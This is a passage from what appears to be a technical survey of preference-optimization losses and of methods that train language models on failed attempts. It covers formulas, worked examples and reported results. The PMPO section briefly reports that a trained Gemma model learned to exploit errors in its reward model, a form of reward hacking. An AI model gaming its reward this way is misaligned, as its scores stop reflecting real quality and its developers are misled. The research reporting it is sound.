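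Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, attribute the problem to replacing comparisons with rewards. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximises the probability that a response wins a comparison. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a certain win implies an infinite difference in reward, but a probability cannot exceed one. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the resulting policy, which multiplies each reference probability by $e^{p/\tau}$ and rescales, where $p$ is the response's average chance of winning and $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty. No response can therefore gain more than a factor of $e^{1/\tau}$ on another. The loss itself is a squared error with a fixed target:

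$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left(\Delta(y^+) - \Delta(y^-) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the target gap is 5. The pair in the table has reached 7, so IPO would raise the probability of the dispreferred response and lower that of the preferred one. The target is the same for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this strengthens the training signal for pairs of nearly equal quality and weakens it for pairs with an obvious winner.

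IPO also controls only the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO keeps the ratio of the two probabilities near the reference model's ratio but does not keep either probability near its own reference value. If the log-probabilities fell to −40 and −47, the IPO loss would be zero.

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) stops the push altogether. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied it to human feedback on summaries and improved on SFT, even with feedback that people had given on a different model's outputs. The loss is

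$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$$

The first part becomes zero once the preferred response is ahead by $\delta$. The pair in the table starts with a gap of 2, so if $\delta = 5$, this part stops pushing down the probability of the dispreferred response when the gap reaches 5. The second part is an ordinary SFT term, which continues to raise the probability of the preferred response.

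*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) groups DPO, IPO and the first part of SLiC into one family of losses that depend on the two responses only through $\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$. Any loss of this form can decrease while the preferred response $y^+$ becomes less likely. The usual remedies are to add an SFT term or remove pairs that are too similar.

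SimPO (simple preference optimization) changes what the loss compares. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that after DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. DPO rewards a response for becoming more likely than it was under the reference model, but the reference model plays no part when the trained model writes an answer. SimPO drops it and uses the average per token:

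$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred response should lead. If the preferred response in the table has 10 tokens and the dispreferred one has 20, their average log-probabilities per token after the DPO update are −2.1 and −1.5, so the model still favours the dispreferred response per token. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, SimPO's factor for this pair would be 0.90, while DPO's has fallen to 0.33.

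When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging, the model produced longer and worse answers. Dropping the reference model saves memory, between 70 and 140 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* also warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO under aggressive training. SimPO has no term that holds the policy near its starting point, but Meng and colleagues found that the policy stayed fairly close, which they attribute to small learning rates, varied data and the robustness of pretrained models.

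One comparison of these losses used AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. After SFT, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model won 8.4% of comparisons, adjusted for length. Further training raised this to 10.9% with SLiC, 11.8% with IPO, 15.1% with DPO and 21.5% with SimPO. The ranking was less consistent on Arena-Hard, a set of technical questions, where an instruction-tuned Mistral model scored 18.9% with SLiC and 16.3% with DPO. The preference training also used extra prompts and responses, so the gains over SFT do not measure the value of the dispreferred responses alone.

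### KTO for responses with a single label

Much real feedback rates a single output rather than comparing two, as when a user marks an answer as unhelpful or a checker rejects a plan. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, first tested whether pairs were necessary. They assigned a reward of +1 to each preferred response and −1 to each dispreferred one, then trained on these with a reinforcement learning loss. This method matched DPO on all but the largest model they tried, which had 30 billion parameters, but it was sensitive to its settings.

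Their own method, Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), borrows from prospect theory, the psychologists' account of how people judge gambles. People tend to see outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less to them. KTO treats the log ratio $\Delta(y)$ as the outcome and compares it with a reference point $z_0$:

$$\ell_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta(y) - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \Delta(y))\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

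In theory, $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. If the model makes a good response more likely in a way that also changes much of its other output, $z_0$ rises too and cancels the gain. Measuring $z_0$ exactly would require slow sampling, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each prompt in a batch with the response to another prompt. They average the log ratios of these mismatched pairs and set the result to zero if it is negative. Training treats $z_0$ as a constant, so it changes how strongly each example affects the policy but does not itself pull the policy back towards the reference model.

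The size of the push on $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is

$$\lambda\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big), \qquad z = \Delta(y) - z_0$$

KTO's gradient weight is greatest at $z = 0$ and shrinks in both directions. The downward push on an undesirable response therefore weakens as the response becomes rare, as it should, but it also weakens if the response becomes much more likely. For example, with $\beta = 0.1$ and an undesirable response whose log ratio is 30 above $z_0$, KTO pushes the response down at 18% of full strength, whereas DPO pushes at 95% on a pair that the model orders wrongly by 30. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against mislabelled data, because an example that the model fits so poorly may have the wrong label. They acknowledge that KTO can also neglect examples that are hard but correctly labelled.

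The constants $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight of the desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times that of the undesirable ones. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, $\lambda_U$ would be 1 and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. They suggest giving the undesirable examples more total weight for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad responses matters more.

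The researchers then trained a Mistral-based model on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers to general questions. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 39.0% after SFT, 40.0% with DPO and 53.5% with KTO. With only one response from each pair, which halved the data, KTO still reached 50.0%. In a separate test, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still outperformed its DPO counterpart after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples from the KTO data.

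One ablation shows why the push needs to fade. Replacing the S-shaped function with a straight line keeps the push on every example constant, so training on undesirable responses amounts to reversed SFT. With this change, accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6% to 6.1%. Removing only the reference point lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

KTO's advantage over DPO is less certain. Ethayarajh and colleagues and Meng and colleagues both trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback, after SFT on the same kind of dialogue data, and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2. Ethayarajh and colleagues report win rates of 12.5% for KTO and 7.8% for DPO, while Meng and colleagues report raw win rates of 9.1% for KTO and 12.5% for DPO. Training settings probably explain much of the disagreement. Meng and colleagues stress that every method needs careful tuning. Ethayarajh and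 colleagues say that KTO usually works best with a learning rate 2 to 10 times DPO's, though they used DPO's default rate in most of their comparisons.

Ethayarajh and colleagues expect KTO to do better than DPO when labels conflict, and worse when labels are clean. Suppose 60% of readers prefer answer A to answer B, but the reference model gives B 100 times the probability of A. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best DPO policy multiplies A's relative probability by $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58, so B remains 1.7 times as likely as A. A KTO update with equal $\lambda$ values keeps raising A relative to B. This is an advantage only if the majority is right, and if the reference model is strong, B might be the better answer.

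### Negative preference optimization

When only bad examples are available, one can delete the preferred response from the DPO loss. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,\Delta(y^-)\big)$$

The gradient of the NPO loss is that of the reversed SFT loss multiplied by the shrinking weight from the previous section. The constant $\beta$ determines how far a response's log-probability must fall before the weight becomes small. The dispreferred response in the table has fallen by 8, which gives a weight of 0.62 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.0007 at $\beta = 1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 and NPO becomes reversed SFT. Unlike DPO's weight, NPO's depends only on the dispreferred response, so it shrinks as that response becomes less likely, regardless of what happens to any preferred one.

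*Negative Preference Optimization* proves that, for a simple logistic model, drift from the starting point under NPO grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The paper's main experiments use TOFU, a test in which a model learns facts about 200 invented authors and must then forget some of them. Afterward, it should behave like a model that never saw the forgotten authors. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with SFT on the remaining authors passed a statistical test of similarity to such a model while largely preserving other abilities.

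The SFT term protected other knowledge, and raising its weight from 0 to 2 also improved forgetting, possibly because the term preserved the format of a sensible answer while NPO removed the specific facts. NPO alone gives the model no information about what to write instead.

### PMPO and the missing target

In *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) derived a loss in which that information comes from the reference model. Google DeepMind's method, PMPO, is a preference-based version of the earlier algorithm maximum a posteriori policy optimisation. It accepts good examples, bad examples or any mixture of the two.

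The aim is to maximise the probability that a response succeeds. Let $p(S\mid y,x)$ be the chance that response $y$ is a success. The method first constructs an improved distribution by reweighting the reference model's responses by their chance of success:

$$\hat q(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p(S\mid y,x)}{1-f(x)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the reference model's failure rate on the prompt. It then trains the policy to imitate $\hat q$ by maximising $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat q}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. If every response is simply a success or a failure, this is essentially rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

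To use the failures, Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace the chance of success with one minus the chance of failure. The improved distribution stays the same, but the objective now has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat q}\log\pi_\theta = \frac{1}{1-f}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\log\pi_\theta \;-\; f\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}^-}\log\pi_\theta\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}^-$ contains the reference model's failures. The first part rewards the policy for imitating everything that the reference model writes, and the second subtracts the failures. Apart from a constant, the first part equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. Dividing by $f/(1-f)$ gives an objective for negative examples:

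$$\mathcal{J}^-(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}^-}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;-\; \frac{1}{f(x)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

The KL term therefore follows from the derivation, and its direction is the opposite of the usual RLHF penalty. It becomes very large if the policy gives almost no probability to something the reference model often writes, so it provides both a lower bound and a target. For simplicity, Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace $1/f(x)$ with a constant $\beta$ for all prompts.

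Suppose the reference model fails half the time on a planning problem, so that $1/f = 2$. With $\beta = 2$, the upward pull on the probability of each failed plan exactly cancels the downward push, and the best policy is the reference model with all the failures removed. A larger $\beta$ keeps the best policy closer to the reference model. With $\beta = 3$, it still fails 25% of the time. With $\beta = 1.5$, the push on failed plans exceeds the pull, and the objective again improves without limit as their probability approaches zero.

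Positive examples need no such term. The objective $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}^+}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ already has a maximum, which the policy reaches by matching the accepted responses. Both objectives estimate the same quantity from different samples, so PMPO can combine them:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}^+}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}^-}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

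Setting $\alpha = 1$ uses only positive examples, and $\alpha = 0$ uses only negative ones. Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest $\alpha = 0.5$ when both kinds of label are equally reliable. In most experiments, they set $\beta$ to 0 for positive examples alone, 2.0 for negative examples alone and 0.5 for both together.

They first tested PMPO on mathematical functions with a known optimum, which all three versions optimised, and then on simulated bodies that had to stand, walk, run or handle objects. In each situation, the policy proposed four actions, and they used a learned estimate of future reward to mark the best two as accepted and the others as rejected. All three versions learned these tasks too. Training on negative examples alone worked only with $\beta$ above 1.0, and could quickly collapse without the KL term. With positive examples alone, $\beta$ made little difference.

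The effect was largest for a robot that stacks objects. The researchers had 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them poor, and labelled the actions in the first 40,000 as accepted or rejected. They could not compute the KL term exactly, so they approximated it by imitating all the recordings, the robotics equivalent of SFT.

| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all recordings | 24 |
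| Accepted actions only | 27 |
| Imitation plus accepted actions | 26 |
| Imitation plus rejected actions | 77 |
| Imitation plus accepted and rejected actions | 93 |

Rejected actions were decisive here because the robot had learned many bad habits from imitation, which the negative term removed. There were also too few accepted actions to learn from them alone. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they built the dataset to make the effect strong and that it may be weaker in more natural settings.

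The language experiment used Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and 500,000 user prompts. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and a reward model marked the top two as accepted and the bottom two as rejected. Training on only the accepted or only the rejected responses improved the reward, but training on both was faster and roughly matched DPO. Training on negative examples alone again required a strong KL term. The stated condition for stable training is $\beta > 1-\alpha$, meaning that the total upward pull from the reference model must exceed the total downward push on the negative examples.

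GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original on new prompts. The combined version's reward had been rising fastest, but its win rate fell partway through training because it had learned to exploit errors in the reward model. The negative-only result depends on favourable conditions. The rejected responses were fresh samples from the model, so training penalised text it was likely to produce. The KL term was also accurate, because the researchers computed it over the whole vocabulary at every position in a sampled response.

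### Data needs and limits on the downward push

| Loss | Data needed | What limits the downward push |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs of responses to the same prompt | Fades as the gap widens relative to the reference model, but not if both responses fall together |
| IPO | Pairs | Stops at a fixed gap and reverses beyond it |
| SLiC | Pairs | Stops once the preferred response leads by $\delta$ |
| SimPO | Pairs, with no reference model | Fades as the per-token lead grows past $\gamma$ |
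| KTO | Single responses labelled good or bad, in unequal numbers if necessary | Fades when the response becomes much less likely than under the reference model, and also when it becomes much more likely |
| NPO | Bad responses only | Fades as the response becomes less likely than under the reference model |
| PMPO | Good responses, bad responses or both | A KL term pulls up everything the reference model tends to write, if $\beta$ is large enough |

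## Failed attempts used as labelled training text

The losses in the previous section can all lower the probability of a bad response. Methods that label failed attempts instead keep the ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, and developers put the good label in the prompt at test time. For an attempt $y$ with label $c$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,c,\,y)} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)$$

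Training needs no reference model, and the loss cannot fall below zero, so it avoids the runaway updates of reversed SFT.

### Where the benefit has to come from

Suppose that at step 3 of the block problem, 90% of successful plans pick up B and 10% pick up C, a harmless detour. Of the failed plans, 70% pick up A, and 30% pick up B and go wrong later. SFT on equal numbers of successful and failed plans, without labels, would teach the model to pick up A 35% of the time. With labels, a model that fits the data perfectly never picks up A after the good label, and picks up B 90% of the time. But rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which deletes the failures, gives the same result, so with unlimited data, labelled failures add nothing.

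Any benefit from training on labelled failures has to come from having too few successes. The model uses the same parameters after both labels, so training on a failure after the bad label also changes what the model writes after the good one. In the notation used earlier for side effects, the change is roughly $\eta\,\langle h_{\text{good}}, h_{\text{bad}}\rangle$, which is positive if the model represents the two contexts similarly. Skills that successes and failures share, such as clearing a block before lifting it, can transfer this way. The habit of picking up A too early can also transfer, unless the model associates it with the bad label.

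### Good and bad answers in one text

*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) puts a better and a worse answer to the same prompt into a single training text. The basic format gives the question, then the word "Bad" and the worse answer, then the word "Good" and the better answer. Some templates put the better answer first, so the model is also trained to write a worse one on request. The loss covers the answers but not the feedback words. At test time, the model is prompted for a good answer and writes only that.

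Because the two answers are often similar, the model could reduce its loss by copying the first. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random during training. They also added a loss on pretraining text to preserve the model's general abilities.

Human labellers compared the results with those of other methods on summaries and dialogue, and could declare a tie.

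| Compared with | Summaries: Chain of Hindsight preferred | Summaries: other method preferred | Dialogue: Chain of Hindsight preferred | Dialogue: other method preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on good answers | 44.0% | 28.2% | 39.4% | 19.1% |
| SFT with one label per answer | 42.3% | 29.6% | 36.8% | 22.1% |
| SFT plus unlikelihood on bad answers | 61.7% | 21.4% | 56.0% | 13.9% |
| RLHF | 45.3% | 30.8% | 36.9% | 23.4% |

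When compared against Chain of Hindsight, SFT with one label per answer did only a little better than plain SFT, so most of Chain of Hindsight's gain probably came from showing the two answers together. The wording of the feedback mattered less. When labellers compared models trained with full sentences of feedback to models trained with bare labels, they declared a tie 74% of the time.

Chain of Hindsight was slightly worse than SFT for the smallest models. Small models may have trouble treating a bad example in the prompt as something to avoid. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six instruction-tuned models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Leaving a failed tool call (a command to an external program) in the context raised the relative probability of repeating it from 0.06 to 0.54. These models had not been trained with Chain of Hindsight, so the result shows the tendency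 that such training would have to overcome.

### Asking for an incorrect solution

Chain of Hindsight needs a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, and on hard problems there may be no good one. In *Learning From Failure*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 attempt about 7,000 school mathematics problems three times each, and it never solved about 2,000 of them. Their method, negative-aware training, can still use those failures because it labels every attempt separately. It adds a sentence to each prompt that asks for a correct solution if the attempt succeeded and an incorrect one if it failed.

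Each attempt is a short trajectory in which the model writes its reasoning, calls a calculator and reads the result. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on 2,000 or 5,000 successes, with or without 10,000 failures. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Model and number of successes | Successes only | With unlabelled failures | With labelled failures |
|---|---|---|---|
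| 7 billion parameters, 2,000 | 55.9% | 63.4% | 64.6% |
| 7 billion parameters, 5,000 | 64.2% | 65.0% | 67.4% |
| 13 billion parameters, 2,000 | 65.2% | 66.5% | 67.7% |
| 13 billion parameters, 5,000 | 70.8% | 69.1% | 71.3% |

The largest gain, 8.7 points, came mostly from the extra text, since unlabelled failures alone raised accuracy by 7.5 points. With the larger model and more successes, unlabelled failures lowered accuracy and labelled failures raised it by only 0.5 points. Labelling the failures added between 1.2 and 2.5 points in all four settings.

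Some of the benefit of the extra text may come from more training. Every model was trained for two passes over its data, so the one with 2,000 successes and 10,000 failures received six times as many updates as the one with successes alone. The failures also covered problems that had no successful attempts.

The method also helped with question answering. On StrategyQA, yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 55.4% to 62.4% with unlabelled failures and to 65.8% with labelled ones. On HotpotQA, where the model has to search the web and combine facts, exact matches rose only from 27.4% to 28.8%. Giving near misses a different label from worse failures raised this to 29.8%.

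The meaning of the labels made almost no difference. Average mathematics accuracy was 63.6% with the normal labels, 63.3% with "correct" and "incorrect" swapped, and 64.0% with two random strings. The model evidently learned the labels as arbitrary tags for each group of examples, without using what it already knew about correctness. Average accuracy varied by up to 0.9 points across the five pairs of labels tested, nearly as much as the smallest gains attributed to labelling.

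Labelling the failed attempts only partly stopped the model from imitating their faulty tool calls. In the training data, 4.0% of tool calls were faulty in the successes-only set, against 15.3% when failures were included. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model made faulty calls 3.6% of the time with successes only, 10.5% with unlabelled failures and 7.9% with labelled ones. Adding labelled failures nevertheless raised its accuracy on the same problems from 35.6% to 46.9%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to better reasoning between the calls.

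This trade-off depends on which model wrote the failures. When they came from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model instead of GPT-3.5, average accuracy was lower than with training on successes only, by 3.2 points with 2,000 successes and 6.2 points with 5,000. *ReflectRL* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different method, which prompts a model to reflect on a failed attempt. A stronger model's failures helped most, the model's own failures helped little, and a weaker model's failures hurt performance. GPT-3.5's failures may have been useful mainly as demonstrations by a more capable model.

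The same reservation applies to a later comparison with other training methods. In *NAT*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with less data and a lower learning rate. It averaged 55.9% on the mathematics tests with labelled failures and 54.9% with unlabelled ones. SFT on successes reached 51.0%, Chain of Hindsight 50.1%, direct preference optimization (DPO) 49.6% and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, 51.1%. But DPO and PPO received only the questions and answers and had to rely on exploration, while the other methods were trained on GPT-3.5's reasoning. The comparison shows that a stronger model's attempts are valuable when exploration is resource-intensive, but it provides little evidence about whether labelling failures is better than lowering their probability.

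### A separate adapter for failures

If a label does not keep the mistakes in failed attempts apart from the skills, a developer can store what the model learns from those attempts in separate parameters. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Turning Dust into Gold* with two adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed.

1. Sample eight solutions to each problem from a stronger model and sort them by final answer.
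2. Train the first adapter on the incorrect solutions with the ordinary SFT loss, then freeze it.
3. Train the second adapter on the correct solutions, together with a small attention unit that decides how to combine the two.

At each layer and token, the unit combines the adapters' outputs $h_{\text{pos}}$ and $h_{\text{neg}}$:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \alpha_{\text{pos}} W h_{\text{pos}} + \alpha_{\text{neg}} W h_{\text{neg}}, \qquad -0.5 \le \alpha_{\text{neg}} \le 0.5$$

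The matrix $W$ is one of the unit's learned parameters. The model adds what it learned from failures when $\alpha_{\text{neg}}$ is positive and subtracts it when $\alpha_{\text{neg}}$ is negative. On average, $\alpha_{\text{neg}}$ was positive at the start of a solution and negative later. Li and colleagues suggest that the failure adapter first helps the model choose an overall approach, then helps it avoid mistakes in the detailed steps.

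On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model reached 5.3% accuracy after supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from GPT-3.5. Adding incorrect solutions without labels reduced this to 3.0%. Using two adapters, one trained on correct solutions and one on incorrect ones, raised it to 6.8%, but the same two-adapter structure reached 6.6% when trained on correct solutions only. The failures thus account for about 0.2 points of the 1.5-point gain over fine-tuning, and the extra structure for the rest. Accuracy was 6.3% when the weight on the failure adapter could not go below zero, which suggests that being able to subtract that adapter's output helps, though the differences are small.

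Li and colleagues also compared a model trained only on successes with one trained only on failures. The first solved 253 test problems and the second solved 166, with only 29 in common. The researchers take this as evidence that failures contain knowledge that successes lack. At such low accuracy, though, two models trained on different samples of successes might also have solved mostly different problems.

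Failed attempts can also be used less directly, without training a model to imitate them. Li and colleagues trained a ranking model on correct and incorrect solutions and used its scores to weight a vote among 16 sampled answers. This raised the two-adapter model's accuracy from 9.3% with an unweighted vote to 9.8%, even though the ranking model distinguished correct from incorrect solutions only about 60% of the time.

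### Training on failures without any label

*Learning from Mistakes* also removes the label. The researchers had Qwen3-8B write long chains of reasoning for mathematics problems and for MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. They then ran SFT on correct chains, on an equal number of incorrect chains, or on both together. The incorrect chains were ordinary targets that were not marked as wrong, and training did not try to lower their probability. The students were four Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives average accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

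| Training problems | Test | Before training | Correct chains | Incorrect chains | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 41.0% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 52.7% |
| Mathematics | General reasoning | 44.5% | 51.4% | 66.2% | 65.6% |
| Mathematics | Planning and medicine | 43.0% | 51.0% | 55.4% | 55.2% |
| MMLU | General reasoning | 44.5% | 65.0% | 62.2% | 65.2% |
| MMLU | Mathematics | 41.0% | 50.4% | 54.1% | 50.5% |
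| MMLU | Planning and medicine | 43.0% | 57.3% | 58.0% | 57.5% |

Students trained on incorrect mathematics chains did about as well on mathematics as those trained on correct ones, and much better on general reasoning, which the training had not covered. Across the five students, the advantage averaged 12.0 points on general reasoning and 4.1 on planning and medicine. Incorrect MMLU chains were better than correct ones by only 2.0 points on mathematics and 1.4 on planning and medicine, and were worse by 2.4 points in the training domain.

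The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the mistakes, starting from categories in earlier work, and found 22 recurring patterns in nine groups. They argue that this variety forces the model to learn reasoning that holds up across many situations. But the classification also casts doubt on the main result. Gemini attributed 2,599 of the 3,660 "incorrect" mathematics chains (71%) to evaluation errors, meaning that the reference answer was wrong or the program misread a correct answer. If that is right, most of the mathematical "failures" used for training were correct solutions. The proportion was only 23% for MMLU, where the benefit was much smaller. The two datasets differ in other ways too, so this comparison is not conclusive, but the largest gains cannot confidently be attributed to training on mistakes.

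Test scores may also partly reflect whether a model finishes with an answer the grader can read. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would give about 10%. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

The model trained on incorrect mathematics chains was also less certain while reasoning. Its entropy during the reasoning stage was 1.01 on mathematics, compared with 0.75 for the model trained on correct chains. On other subjects, the figures were 0.92 and 0.67. The researchers report an average increase of 35.67%. The model also wrote words such as "wait" and "maybe" more often, and its pass@k on unfamiliar tests was higher for every $k$ from 4 to 32. Higher entropy might have helped it find more solutions, but greater accuracy alone would also raise pass@k.

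*Learning from Mistakes* then trains on the whole unsorted mixture with a method called gain-based loss weighting (GLOW). It measures how much each example's loss $\ell_i$ fell between one pass over the data and the next, and gives more weight to examples that improved little:

$$\Delta_i^{(t)} = \ell_i^{(t-1)} - \ell_i^{(t)}, \qquad w_i^{(t)} = \alpha\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta\,\Delta_i^{(t)})\big)$$

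With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 12$, an example whose loss did not change gets a weight of 0.50, and one whose loss fell by 0.1 gets 0.23. GLOW uses no correctness labels, but incorrect chains made up 75% to 80% of the most heavily weighted examples early in training because their loss fell more slowly. All weights are positive, so GLOW trains on incorrect chains, many of them heavily weighted, and never directly lowers their probability.

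For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the mean of the six averages in the table was 2.1 points higher with GLOW than with ordinary SFT on the mixture. GLOW was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning on school mathematics. MMLU accuracy after that training was 76.5%, compared with 72.8% when starting from ordinary SFT. However, GLOW did not always beat filtering, since the 32-billion-parameter model trained on MMLU scored 75.8% on general reasoning with GLOW and 77.4% with correct chains alone.

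### Why wrong answers can be useful text

One faulty step can make an answer wrong. In an example from *Learning from Mistakes*, a problem shows a graph of the distance a car has travelled and asks for its average speed. The model reads each gridline as 40 miles, though the labels increase by 40 miles every two gridlines. It then correctly finds the elapsed time, divides distance by time and checks the total against the hourly distances, but it answers 64 miles per hour instead of 32. RFT would discard the whole chain, while SFT on it reinforces the misreading along with many valid steps. Methods that locate the faulty step can treat it differently from the valid ones.

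Incorrect chains may also reduce overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples instead of learning something general. The students in *Learning from Mistakes* made 20 passes over a few thousand chains. The loss dropped sharply at the start of each pass with correct chains, a typical sign of memorisation, but fell more smoothly with incorrect ones. Intermediate results for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics fit this explanation only in part, because the model trained on correct chains lost little of what it had gained. Most of the difference arose because training on incorrect chains kept helping. Average accuracy on general reasoning was 48.7% after 5 passes and 51.4% after 20 with correct chains, compared with 54.3% and 66.2% with incorrect ones.

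The benefit may not carry over to models that already reason well. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, average accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.6 points for all three models tested when SFT on incorrect chains followed reinforcement learning. Results outside mathematics were mixed. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 69.8% to 74.5% on school science questions, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 39.9% to 36.9% on graduate-level ones.

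### Errors that remain in the training target

When a model trains on a failed attempt labelled as bad, the label can at best limit the mistake to text that follows the bad label. The mistake becomes less likely after the good label only when training on successes makes the alternatives more likely. If no success covers the same situation, nothing counters the mistake after the good label.

The SFT loss can produce a real downward push if the failures train a different distribution. *NFT* (2025) starts from the fact that a model's attempts are a mixture of its successes and failures. If the model solves a problem with probability $r$, then

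$$\pi = r\,\pi^{+} + (1-r)\,\pi^{-}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi^{-} = \frac{\pi - r\,\pi^{+}}{1-r}$$

where $\pi$ is the model that wrote the attempts, and $\pi^{+}$ and $\pi^{-}$ are the distributions of its successes and failures. NFT puts the model in training in the place of $\pi^{+}$ and maximises the likelihood of the failures under the resulting $\pi^{-}$. Suppose that $r = 0.5$ and the original model writes a certain invalid block plan 30% of the time. If the new model also gives it 0.3, then $\pi^{-}$ gives it 0.3. If the new model lowers it to 0.1, $\pi^{-}$ rises to 0.5, and at zero it reaches its maximum of 0.6. Making the failure more likely under $\pi^{-}$ therefore requires making it less likely under the model that developers will use.

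## Reinforcement learning from successes and failures

Training on labelled failures teaches the model to imitate them when the prefix marks a failure. Reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of failures, by an amount that depends on how well the model's other attempts did. The attempts usually come from the model being trained, so the data change as the model improves.

### The REINFORCE update and its baseline

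Suppose the model writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and a checker returns a reward $r$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, raises the average reward by following this gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\, r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

When correct answers get a reward of 1 and incorrect answers get 0, the incorrect answers contribute nothing to the update. The update is then SFT on the model's own correct answers, in other words rejection-sampling fine-tuning with fresh samples at every step.

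Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward gives the advantage, $A = r - b$. With $b = 0.25$, a success has an advantage of +0.75 and a failure has one of −0.25, so training now pushes failures down. The average update doesn't change, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big] = b\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = 0$$

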